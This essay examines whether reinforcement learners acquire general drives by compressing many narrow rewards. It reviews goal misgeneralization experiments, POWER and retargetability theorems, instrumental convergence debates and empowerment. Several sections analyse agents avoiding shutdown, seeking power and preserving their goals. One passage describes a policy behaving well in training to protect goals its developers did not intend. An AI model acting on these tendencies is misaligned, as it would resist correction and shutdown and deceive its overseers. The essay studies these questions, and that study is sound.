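# Do general drives form in learners as compressions of many narrow rewards?

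## What a general drive is, and how narrow rewards could produce one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, doing more of whatever brought it reward. Psychologists describe much animal learning in similar terms. The rewards are usually specific, such as a food pellet or a finished program, yet animals and people also show broad motives, such as curiosity or a desire to gain control or gather resources. Researchers disagree about whether artificial learners will develop such motives too. One proposed way they could is compression. A single broad motive can replace many narrow ones, so a learner trained on many narrow rewards might acquire the broad motive because it takes less memory or is easier to learn.

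Suppose a simulated learner lives in a small town where shops sell twenty items (such as an apple, a rope or a lamp) for coins, and coins lie about the streets. In each episode a customer asks for one of the items, and the learner receives a reward of 1 for delivering it and nothing for anything else. After enough training the learner will collect coins, even though it is never rewarded for holding them, because it can't deliver anything without them. It may or may not also come to *want* coins. We could find out only by seeing whether it still collects them when the shops are shut.

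The rule that pays 1 for the right delivery is the *reward function*. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*, written π. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a situation. In the standard formalism, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) set out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value of situation s under policy π is

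$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Twenty items make twenty tasks, and the *task distribution* p gives the frequency of each. Training on all of them pushes the policy towards the highest average return:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{i} p(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $R_i$ pays only for item i. Now put in some numbers: γ = 0.9, all tasks equally likely. A learner at a shop that stocks everything, with enough money, needs one step to buy and one to deliver, so its value is 0.9 whatever the customer wants. A learner at the customer's door with an apple in hand has a value of 1 if the customer wants an apple and, supposing the episode is nearly over, 0 otherwise. Averaged over the twenty tasks, that is 0.9 for the coins and 0.05 for the apple. No reward function contains a coin, and coins still come out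 eighteen times as valuable.

### Drive or strategy

The 0.9 is a correct estimate, and a learner that collects coins because of it, but stops once they are no longer useful, is following an *instrumental strategy*. A *general drive*, by contrast, is a motive that acts across many tasks and persists even where it does not serve the task at hand.

(The word has a looser use in the AI literature. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied it to "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and Omohundro (2013), in *rational agents have universal drives*, derived these tendencies as instrumental subgoals. By that usage a flawless planner that picks up coins only when it needs them already has a coin drive. In the narrower sense it has none.)

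The difference matters because very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards, depending on the motive behind it, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues for AI systems. It is also hard to see from training behaviour alone. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat a learner's objective as something to infer from what it does. Let R be a reward for items alone and R′ a reward for items plus a little for each coin. An observer who watches a stretch of behaviour τ should update like this:

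$$\frac{P(R' \mid \tau)}{P(R \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(R')}{P(R)} \times \frac{p(\tau \mid R')}{p(\tau \mid R)}$$

While the shops are open, R and R′ reward nearly the same coin collecting, so the last ratio stays near 1 and the observer learns almost nothing. Training likewise barely favours one objective over the other, so the outcome depends mostly on the built-in biases of the network and its training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect those biases to favour proxies that are simpler than the true goal or occur more often, and coins are both simpler and more frequent.

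Telling the two apart requires situations that training left out, and there are three main tests. In the *carry-over* test, the learner is asked for a twenty-first item. A learner that has memorised twenty separate errands will struggle, while one with a general disposition towards coins will start collecting them. A good planner will also collect them, so this test separates general dispositions from narrow ones but doesn't separate drive from strategy. The *persistence* test makes the coins useless, for example by leaving the requested item free on the pavement, and checks whether the learner still picks them up. The *sacrifice* test makes collecting coins reduce the reward. If fetching them adds five steps to the trip in all, the delay cuts the delivery's value to about 0.59 of what it was, so a learner that still fetches them gives up about two-fifths of its reward.

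The closest published experiment to this one is by Langosco and colleagues, who adapted a maze game called Keys and Chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opened chests bring reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse ratio. In the test mazes, the trained agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory and left the remaining chests shut. This behavior shows persistence, and also sacrifice, because the delay lowers the discounted return. It provides little evidence of carry-over, because only the ratio of keys to chests had changed.

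*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to compare the goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that rewards keys for their own sake. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to roughly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the behaviour differs because the proxy goal favours long detours. Training only on levels of the first kind therefore does almost nothing to correct an agent that pursues the proxy goal.

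Training on levels where the means is useless seems to remedy this. In a game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters; a collision destroys both monster and shield. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in 200-step episodes. One trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches with no monsters left, behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on the full 200. The effect of variety in training therefore depends on its kind. More errands that all need coins should strengthen a general coin habit, while a few days with the shops shut should make the habit conditional.

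The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in small text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model seems to fetch the key mainly as a means of reaching the goal, but with some tendency to fetch it even when it doesn't help. The researchers conjecture that this tendency comes from associations acquired in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. It would then be a learned association rather than a compression of many rewards.

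They also found a reason to be cautious about persistence tests in general. In their ordinary mazes, they decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 58% of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal if that map had been correct. A learner that heads for useless coins may simply be wrong about where things are or whether the shops are open.

### Where a drive could sit

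"The learner has a coin drive" could describe three quite different arrangements, and compression means something different in each.

The drive could be part of the reward function. Evolution, the standard example, shaped what animals find rewarding, and each animal then learned the rest. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an "optimal reward framework" in which an outer search picks the reward function that gives learners the highest fitness across a range of environments. If every environment has coins but the useful items differ from place to place, a reward for coins may produce higher fitness than a reward for any list of items. The compression is in the reward function, which captures what the environments have in common, so the learner itself doesn't need to prefer simplicity. Each learner picks up the local details during its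 lifetime.

A drive could also form during learning, in the policy or the value function, with the reward function unchanged. Compression then saves network capacity, because one coin-fetching routine serves twenty errands. But if the network runs that routine only when an errand requires coins, it has compressed its means of completing errands without acquiring a drive. For a drive to form, the network must lose that restriction or never learn it.

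Policy and value function can also disagree. In CoinRun, another of the games that Langosco and colleagues used, the goal is a coin, which in training always lay by the wall at the right-hand end. The value function learned to rate positions against that wall highest, whether or not the coin was there, while the policy learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, past the positions its value function rated highest. In that case, there is no single answer to what the agent was after.

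The third possibility is an explicit goal, such as *have money*, which the learner represents and reasons towards. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Here compression shortens a description, replacing a list of twenty sentences with one. But in the coin case, *have money* does not imply *bring this customer a lamp*, so a learner that kept only the short version would stop earning reward. A coin goal can summarize what the errands share, but the learner still needs the rest of the list.

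How long a drive should last depends on whether it is in the value function or the reward function. Singh and colleagues liken the value function to what psychologists call secondary reward, the appeal that a neutral thing gains by predicting food or another primary reward. Secondary rewards fade unless the pairing recurs. A coin drive in the value function should therefore weaken once coins stop buying things, as long as the agent keeps learning, whereas one in the reward function would stay. The key-collecting agent gives no evidence on this, because the researchers tested it in new mazes without letting it train there.

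### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

*Extrinsic reward* is reward for the outcome that defines the task or counts as fitness (here, the delivery). *Intrinsic reward* is reward for something only indirectly tied to that outcome, such as novelty or control. Engineers commonly add the two with adjustable weights, $r = \alpha\, r_{int} + \beta\, r_{ext}$, as Aubret and colleagues describe. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar weighted sum. The term "intrinsic" goes back to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward.

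In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, only a continuum from rewards closely tied to reproductive success to rewards distantly tied to it. On a strict reading, even eating and sex belong on this continuum, since they merely predict reproductive success. Barto and colleagues reject two ways of drawing a sharper line. The first places extrinsic rewards outside the learner and intrinsic ones inside, but brains generate all their reward signals internally, and even the reward from food depends on how full the animal is. The second equates intrinsic reward with secondary, learned reward, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

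Others do distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation, but by different criteria. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, separates them by function. In animals, extrinsic motivations serve to acquire material resources, and intrinsic ones to acquire knowledge and skills that become useful later. He adds that they also differ in timing, since hunger goes away and comes back, while curiosity about a particular fact typically goes away for good once the animal has learned it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment.

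Whether an innate reward for coins counts as intrinsic depends on which of these definitions is used. The reward is indirectly tied to deliveries, so it falls towards the intrinsic end of Barto and colleagues' continuum. Baldassarre's scheme would make it extrinsic in an animal, because coins are a material resource. Belikov's definition makes it intrinsic if the learner can observe how many coins it holds. The continuum is the useful part for the question of general drives, because it describes how far the rewarded thing is from the outcome that counts.

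### The rival answers

Some writers expect a few broad drives. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine one version, Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them instincts for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives reasons that concern training more directly. Piecemeal motives do badly in each new situation they don't cover, so training keeps strengthening whatever works more widely. A broad motive may also take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. And a means can become an end if training never includes an occasion for *not* pursuing it, because the circuitry for holding back is then never used, and a simpler network leaves it out. The essay mainly discusses the pursuit of reward and of long-term goals, so applying the argument to coins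 or curiosity is an extrapolation. If it does apply, the coin learner should pick up coins on every kind of errand, whether the shops are open or shut.

The same essay also gives reasons to expect many narrow motives. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough, and context-bound habits run faster than general reasoning. Shard theory also supports this view, since it describes learned values as influences that are active in contexts like those where they earned reward. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, offers a human example. Humans could have evolved one overriding drive for descendants and wanted hot meals only as a means to it, but they evolved a separate desire for hot meals. If the learner's motives are similarly narrow, it would collect useless coins on streets and errands that resemble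 its training, and walk past them elsewhere.

The remaining answer is that no lasting drive forms, because a competent learner works out what the current goal requires and does that. Singh and colleagues quote a supporting result from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understands the causal and statistical structure of its world does strictly better if it cares only about the number of its descendants than if it also cares about intermediate things like food and sex. Caring about those things has evolutionary value when the agent lacks that understanding. Both broad and narrow drives would then make up for what a learner doesn't know, and a learner that knew exactly when coins buy things would not need to like coins. GPT-OSS-20B left the keys alone in 83% of the doorless runs, which fits this answer reasonably well, but the behaviour of the agent in Keys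 and Chests, a small network that can't reason step by step, doesn't fit it.

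## Why many different goals favour the same intermediate states

A learner that plans for each goal from scratch may still do much the same thing for most of them. People saving for a house, a boat or an operation all want money. Omohundro's tendencies rest on this observation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that staying alive, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources would help with a wide range of final goals, and concluded that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

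These are instrumental strategies rather than general drives, but they matter for the compression idea because a learner could compress behaviour that many tasks share. How much behaviour the tasks share depends on the mix of tasks and on when the learner finds out which task it faces.

### A junction with four end states

A learner stands at a junction. Going left takes it straight to an end state, L. Going right takes it to a hub, where it can choose among three other end states, A, B and C. Each task gives every end state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The hub itself gives no reward, and for now a later reward counts as much as an earlier one.

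Suppose the learner never finds out which task it is on. Its policy then can't vary with the task. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the probability that policy π ends in state s. The average return over all tasks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R_i(s) \;=\; \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_i p(i)\,R_i(s) \;=\; \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\bar R(s)$$

We can swap the sums because return is linear in reward and $d_\pi$ is the same for every task. Training on many rewards is therefore equivalent to training on their mean, $\bar R$. In longer episodes, discounted visit counts replace the probabilities, but the derivation is otherwise the same. At the junction, the mean reward is 0.5 everywhere, so both sides are worth 0.5. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same linearity to find the value of a state to an agent whose policy ignores its reward function.

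Varied rewards therefore don't by themselves make a learner value options. If the learner can't tell a thousand narrow rewards apart, they amount to a single average reward. In the coin town, for example, if customers never say what they want, money at the shop is worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. This is slightly less than the 0.05 for an apple at the customer's door, so coins lose their eighteenfold advantage. The learner still needs coins to buy anything, but it gains nothing from being able to choose what to buy.

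Now suppose the learner finds out the rewards just after its first move. At L it has no choice left, so going left is still worth 0.5. At the hub it can take the best of three rewards. All three fall below x with probability x³, so the expected best is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(R_A,R_B,R_C)] = \int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

With n end states, the figure is n/(n+1), so each extra end state adds less than the one before. This late-informed learner goes right every time, so to an observer it looks just like a learner that enjoys having options.

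A learner that knows the rewards from the start simply heads for the best of the four. By symmetry, that one lies on the right in 75% of tasks. This early-informed learner passes through the hub most of the time without attaching any value to hubs, and it needs no taste for options to do so. (The 75% matches the hub's value of 0.75 because the reward at L is uniform: the chance that it falls below the best reward on the right equals that best reward.)

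A learner that prefers having options for their own sake goes right every time, even when it knows the rewards in advance, and earns 0.75 on average. The early-informed learner earns 0.8. The difference comes entirely from the quarter of tasks where L is best, in which the first learner loses 0.2 on average. This is a small example of the sacrifice test. Training penalises the preference if it reveals the task early, but not if it always reveals the task late. If a lasting preference for options forms at all, it is most likely to form in a learner that always got its information late during training and gets it early only afterwards.

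Economists had a model of the late-informed learner long before this. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered a person who picks a menu now and a dish from it later. Kreps assumed that this person never prefers a menu to a longer one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding certain dishes to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu is worth nothing either. Such a person chooses among menus as if maximising

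$$U(M) = \sum_k \max_{x \in M} u_k(x)$$

where each $u_k$ is a taste the person might turn out to have. The preference for long menus comes entirely from not yet knowing which taste will apply.

But the formula also fits someone who likes long menus and values each one by the number of dishes on it. If there is one possible taste per dish, and each taste assigns 1 to its own dish and 0 to every other, the sum equals the number of dishes. Telling the two people apart requires a persistence test, which settles their tastes first and then checks whether they still prefer the long menu.

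### POWER and the symmetry theorems

Turner and colleagues carried this idea into reinforcement learning with a measure they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R$ is the value of a state under the best policy for reward R. The formula subtracts the immediate reward R(s) because the learner is already in s and can't affect that reward. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor in front converts the total to an average per step. If the learner stays in its end state and receives the reward there at every step, L has a POWER of 0.5 and the hub has 0.75, whatever the discount factor.

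The order of operations matters. The learner picks the best policy for each reward function, and only then does the formula average over reward functions. POWER is thus the worth of a state to a learner that is about to find out its task. (Empowerment, an older measure of control, leaves rewards out altogether.)

The theorems compare states without fixing $\mathcal D$. Each policy gives a record of how often the learner would visit each state, with later visits discounted. The records possible from state s are its options. State s "contains a copy" of state s′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every useful record available from s′ into one available from s. At the junction, swapping L with A turns the only future on the left into one of the three on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that when s contains a copy of s′, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions. If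 the learner can also reach the two regions only by the two moves being compared, the move towards the region with more options is optimal for most reward functions.

"Most" here means that if the rewards of any reward function are rearranged over the states in every possible way, at least as many of the rearranged versions favour the larger side as favour the smaller one. This is proved by showing that the swap turns each version that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger, and that no two versions turn into the same one.

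The junction satisfies the exact condition only without discounting, because the end states on the right are one step further away. With discounting, the late-informed learner compares 0.5 with 0.75γ and goes right only if γ is above 2/3. Turner and colleagues have a separate theorem for agents that maximise long-run average reward, which doesn't depend on how many steps it takes to reach an end state. These agents tend to finish in the larger set of end states. A model usually represents shutdown as a single end state that leads nowhere else, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. In Pac-Man, the optimal policy for most reward functions is to dodge the ghost, though few of these functions resemble the game's real scoring.

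The optimal move does not always lead to the state with more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second move is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the better-connected state is a detour for most reward functions. A preference for POWER would therefore usually make an agent that knows its task take a longer route to its goal.

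The junction result fails for some sets of tasks. Suppose each task gives a reward of 1 for a single end state and 0 for the rest. L is the rewarded state in 80% of tasks, and A, B and C split the other 20% evenly. The late-informed learner averages 0.8 by going left and 0.2 by going to the hub, so it goes left, even though the hub leads to three end states and the left to only one. The early-informed learner goes left in 80% of tasks. L also has higher POWER than the hub, because POWER is an average over the tasks that actually occur.

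The theorem still holds. Rearranging this distribution gives four versions, in which the favoured end state is L, A, B or C, and three of the four favour going right. But the learner trains on only one of them, so the actual distribution of its tasks is what matters. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Coins were so valuable in the town because customers wanted twenty different things equally often. If 80% of them wanted apples, an apple at the door would be worth 0.8, nearly as much as money at the shop, which is worth 0.9.

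### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but a small shortfall makes little difference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends POWER-seeking from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones. At the junction, a late-informed learner that always comes within 0.1 of the best available reward still averages at least 0.65 at the hub, compared with 0.5 at L.

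Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, do not assume that agents choose optimally. They treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if, for every setting that makes it choose A, there are n rearrangements that make it choose B, and the rearranged settings are all distinct. So at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, if Pac-Man values death by ghost at 10, a cherry at 5 and an apple at 0, he walks into the ghost. If the value of death is swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, he survives, so at least twice as many settings favour survival as favour death.

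The retargetability condition fails for a procedure that picks the ghost whatever its reward, and for a learning algorithm too weak to reach the alternatives. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never got out of the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could have sent it further. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a method that explores far better, to be much more retargetable. They speculate that algorithms in general become more retargetable as they become more capable.

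The prediction also depends on whether one rearranges rewards among moves or among outcomes. Suppose a player in Montezuma's Revenge has five opening moves, and all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. Rearranging rewards among these moves favours the four fatal ones by at least four to one, but rearranging them among later outcomes favours the ladder, because a dead player can reach almost none of those outcomes. Which rearrangement is appropriate depends on whether the learner's training attaches value to moves or to outcomes, and this can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

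Retargetability is close to the opposite of a general drive, because a retargetable procedure changes its choices when the reward changes. The theorem describes a tendency across many learners, each trained on a different reward, and every one of them could be pursuing B only as a means to an end.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study what happens inside a single trained agent in a new situation. They assume that the agent learned a goal in training, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. Many goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. In CoinRun, for example, the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level would both have done so. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of these goals the *training-compatible goal set*, and assume that training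 picks one of them at random.

The agent then arrives in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so swapping the rewards of two of those states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. If a goal makes shutdown best, we can swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit. The agent can then collect repeatedly the reward it would have collected only once by shutting down, so with a high enough discount factor the new goal favours carrying on. If n states allow this swap, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, that is at least three-quarters, the same figure as at the junction.

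The weak point is the random draw, because nobody has shown that the built-in biases Langosco and colleagues point to resemble a random choice among rearranged rewards. The proof requires that nothing the agent carries over from training affects how it values new states. A learner that had compressed its training into a few broad motives would instead value new states by their resemblance to old ones. It might avoid shutdown or accept it, depending on the motives, and the n/(n+1) figure would no longer apply. The figure would also not apply if training had included the shutdown state, because swapping rewards could then make the goal inconsistent with the training data. Krakovna and Kramar present the random draw and the complete break from training as simplifications for later work to relax.

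*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reason for such goals to emerge that doesn't depend on chance. A policy with broad goals its developers didn't intend could see that misbehaving in training would bring penalties, and so behave well and earn high reward. The reward would then strengthen the goals that motivated the good behaviour. This would make a goal last, but it requires a policy that already has broad goals and can plan around its own training, so it can't explain how a learner with only narrow rewards would get its first broad goal.

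### Objections and replies

A state can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accuses Bostrom of inferring that a state is worth pursuing because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its technology, since doing so would delay the milk. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic objection that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that none of the existing philosophical accounts supports the dangerous conclusion.

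Gallow then draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, he finds no bias towards either. Across sequences of choices, he finds biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such.

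These biases can conflict. Asked about such a case in an online discussion, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger. We can calculate the answer for the junction. Suppose each of the hub's three exits leads to a coin toss between two end states of its own, with all six rewards again independent and uniform. Each exit is then worth the average of two rewards, which tends to be closer to 0.5 than a single reward, so the expected best of the three drops from 0.75 to 0.675. The early-informed learner now goes right in 67.5% of tasks. It still favours the side with more choice, but by a smaller margin, and with enough chance at every exit that margin would nearly vanish.

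*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original thesis. Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree and counts it as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent's goals are random, and every outcome is equally likely to get a given value. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. The junction meets only a looser condition, because the hub gives no access to L and its options include those on the left only after relabelling. Under this condition, the agent is at least as likely to go right as left.

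This partly answers the point about sacrifices. An agent that strictly prefers the larger set will give up something to get it, and the late-informed learner at the junction would give up as much as 0.25 to reach the hub rather than L. Free information also never shrinks an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. But Tarsney concedes that real choices almost never involve one set that fully contains another, and proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of every such random agent.

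An example with four possible outcomes shows the reason for that last result. Suppose one kind of control lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A second kind lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster succeeds with probability 1 using the first kind and 5/6 using the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome succeeds with probability 1/3 using the first kind and 1/2 using the second. Which kind of control gives an agent more power therefore depends on its goal. If many narrow rewards did compress into a taste for control, learners trained to avoid disasters might acquire a taste for a different kind of control than learners trained to hit targets.

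Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems are far too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Even if power helps with many goals, agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad says money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A learner with several motives may likewise leave useful resources alone.

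His objection to counting options is a bigger problem for the symmetry theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With enough states, Dreamland contains a copy of everything outside, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If agents would go in, making them harmless would be easy. But they may not, perhaps because one sheep-counting state is as good as another, and in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

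The junction calculation supports Thorstad here. If a hundred end states have independent rewards, the best of them has an expected reward of about 0.99. If they always share the same reward, that figure falls to 0.5, the same as for a single end state. Extra options therefore add value only to the extent that their rewards differ within the learner's tasks. However, Dreamland does not affect Tarsney's stricter results, because those apply only when the larger set contains all the lotteries in the smaller one, and Dreamland contains only its own.

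Thorstad also questions whether rearranged rewards are relevant to any actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that would make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to turn to crime. He suggests that much the same is true of an agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values.

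This disagreement is about how far learned values carry over to new situations, a question that Krakovna and Kramar set aside by assumption in their proof. Thorstad is optimistic about language models, pointing out that any current one can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But the useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes suggest that explaining a mistake is easier than avoiding it. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, treat convergence as a conditional claim to test at successive stages of a model's training.

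Researchers also disagree about whether an agent would keep a goal once it had formed. Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents to protect their present goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because the agent no longer has that goal afterwards.

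One commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* called this a debate over words. In the commenter's view, the agents to worry about want something in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not one calls that a goal. Another reply is that a planner which scores every action by its expected effect on its current goal will usually give a low score to dropping that goal, even if rationality doesn't require keeping it. The bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes fits this reply.

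Both replies assume an agent that evaluates changes to its own goals. The coin learner does not, so it would not resist if further training gradually removed its preference for coins. Goal preservation could make a drive more durable only in a learner that represents its goals, foresees changes to them and can act to prevent those changes.

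## Empowerment as a stand-in for many rewards

POWER is an average over reward functions, so computing it requires deciding how likely each reward function is. A learner doesn't have those probabilities. If one broad motive is to replace its many narrow rewards, that motive must concern something the learner can estimate from its own experience. One candidate is *empowerment*, a measure of control that doesn't depend on rewards.

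Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) observed in *Empowerment* that a bacterium does well with plenty of sugar, a chimpanzee with high rank in its group, and a person with money in the bank. They asked whether one quantity could replace all three, and answered that each gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more available moves is, on average, a sign of a better position.

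In a later survey, also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not imagined their whole lives with and without it.

### Control measured in bits

The definition treats acting as a way of sending a message. The learner chooses a sequence of n actions, the world does its part, and n steps later the learner observes the state it is in. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that this state can carry about the chosen sequence:

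$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_n \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\, H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A, s)\,\big]$$

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a, and H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how much of that variety comes from chance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the variety that comes from choice. Engineers calculate the same maximum, called channel capacity, to find how much information a noisy telephone line can carry.

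If every move has only one possible result, the chosen sequence fixes the outcome and the second entropy is zero. The entropy of the outcomes is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely. The learner can make them equally likely by keeping one sequence for each reachable state and picking among those sequences uniformly at random. With N reachable states, the entropy of the outcomes is then log₂ N, and so is the empowerment.

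At the junction from the previous section, the hub leads to three end states, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. L leads nowhere else and has 0 bits. In the coin town, counting only what the learner holds one step later, a learner at the shop with money can end up with any one of twenty items or none, so its empowerment is log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. Without money, its empowerment at the same shop is 0 bits. Having coins therefore gives the learner higher empowerment, and calculating this requires no information about what customers want.

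Empowerment and POWER grow at different rates, though. With independent uniform rewards, going from 100 end states to 200 raises POWER only from 0.990 to 0.995. The same step adds a full bit of empowerment, as does every later doubling. A learner that sought empowerment would therefore keep making sacrifices for extra options long after they had almost stopped adding reward.

The measure also depends on what the learner can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if the reader perceives only the page, but two different results if the reader also feels which hand moved. They also describe an animal living in total darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment, the animal would lose its eyes, because they detect none of the effects of its actions. But if it could produce a flash of light, it would keep both the flash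 and the eyes, whether or not flashing did it any good.

### Having options and using them

Researchers distinguish two forms of empowerment. *Potential empowerment* is the maximum in the formula, or how much control a learner could exert from a given state. *Effective empowerment* is how much control a particular way of behaving actually exerts. If a learner at the hub always takes the exit to A, its effective empowerment is 0 bits, while the hub's potential empowerment is still 1.58 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. Staying at the summit keeps every trail open, which illustrates potential empowerment, while walking down one trail or another illustrates effective empowerment.

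A learner rewarded for potential empowerment at every step would go to the summit and stay there. In the coin town, it would keep its coins unless a purchase opened up more options than the money did. A learner rewarded for effective empowerment would buy something different every time. Either would deliver what the customer asked for only by luck. Empowerment can prepare a learner for a task, but once the task is known, the learner needs something else to guide it.

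### Does control help with unknown rewards?

Salge and colleagues proposed three hypotheses. The first is that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. The second is that evolution makes organisms more empowered. The third, which they call the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, is that empowerment gives an artificial agent a motivation that is useful for many different goals. They wrote that the work so far was not conclusive for any of the three.

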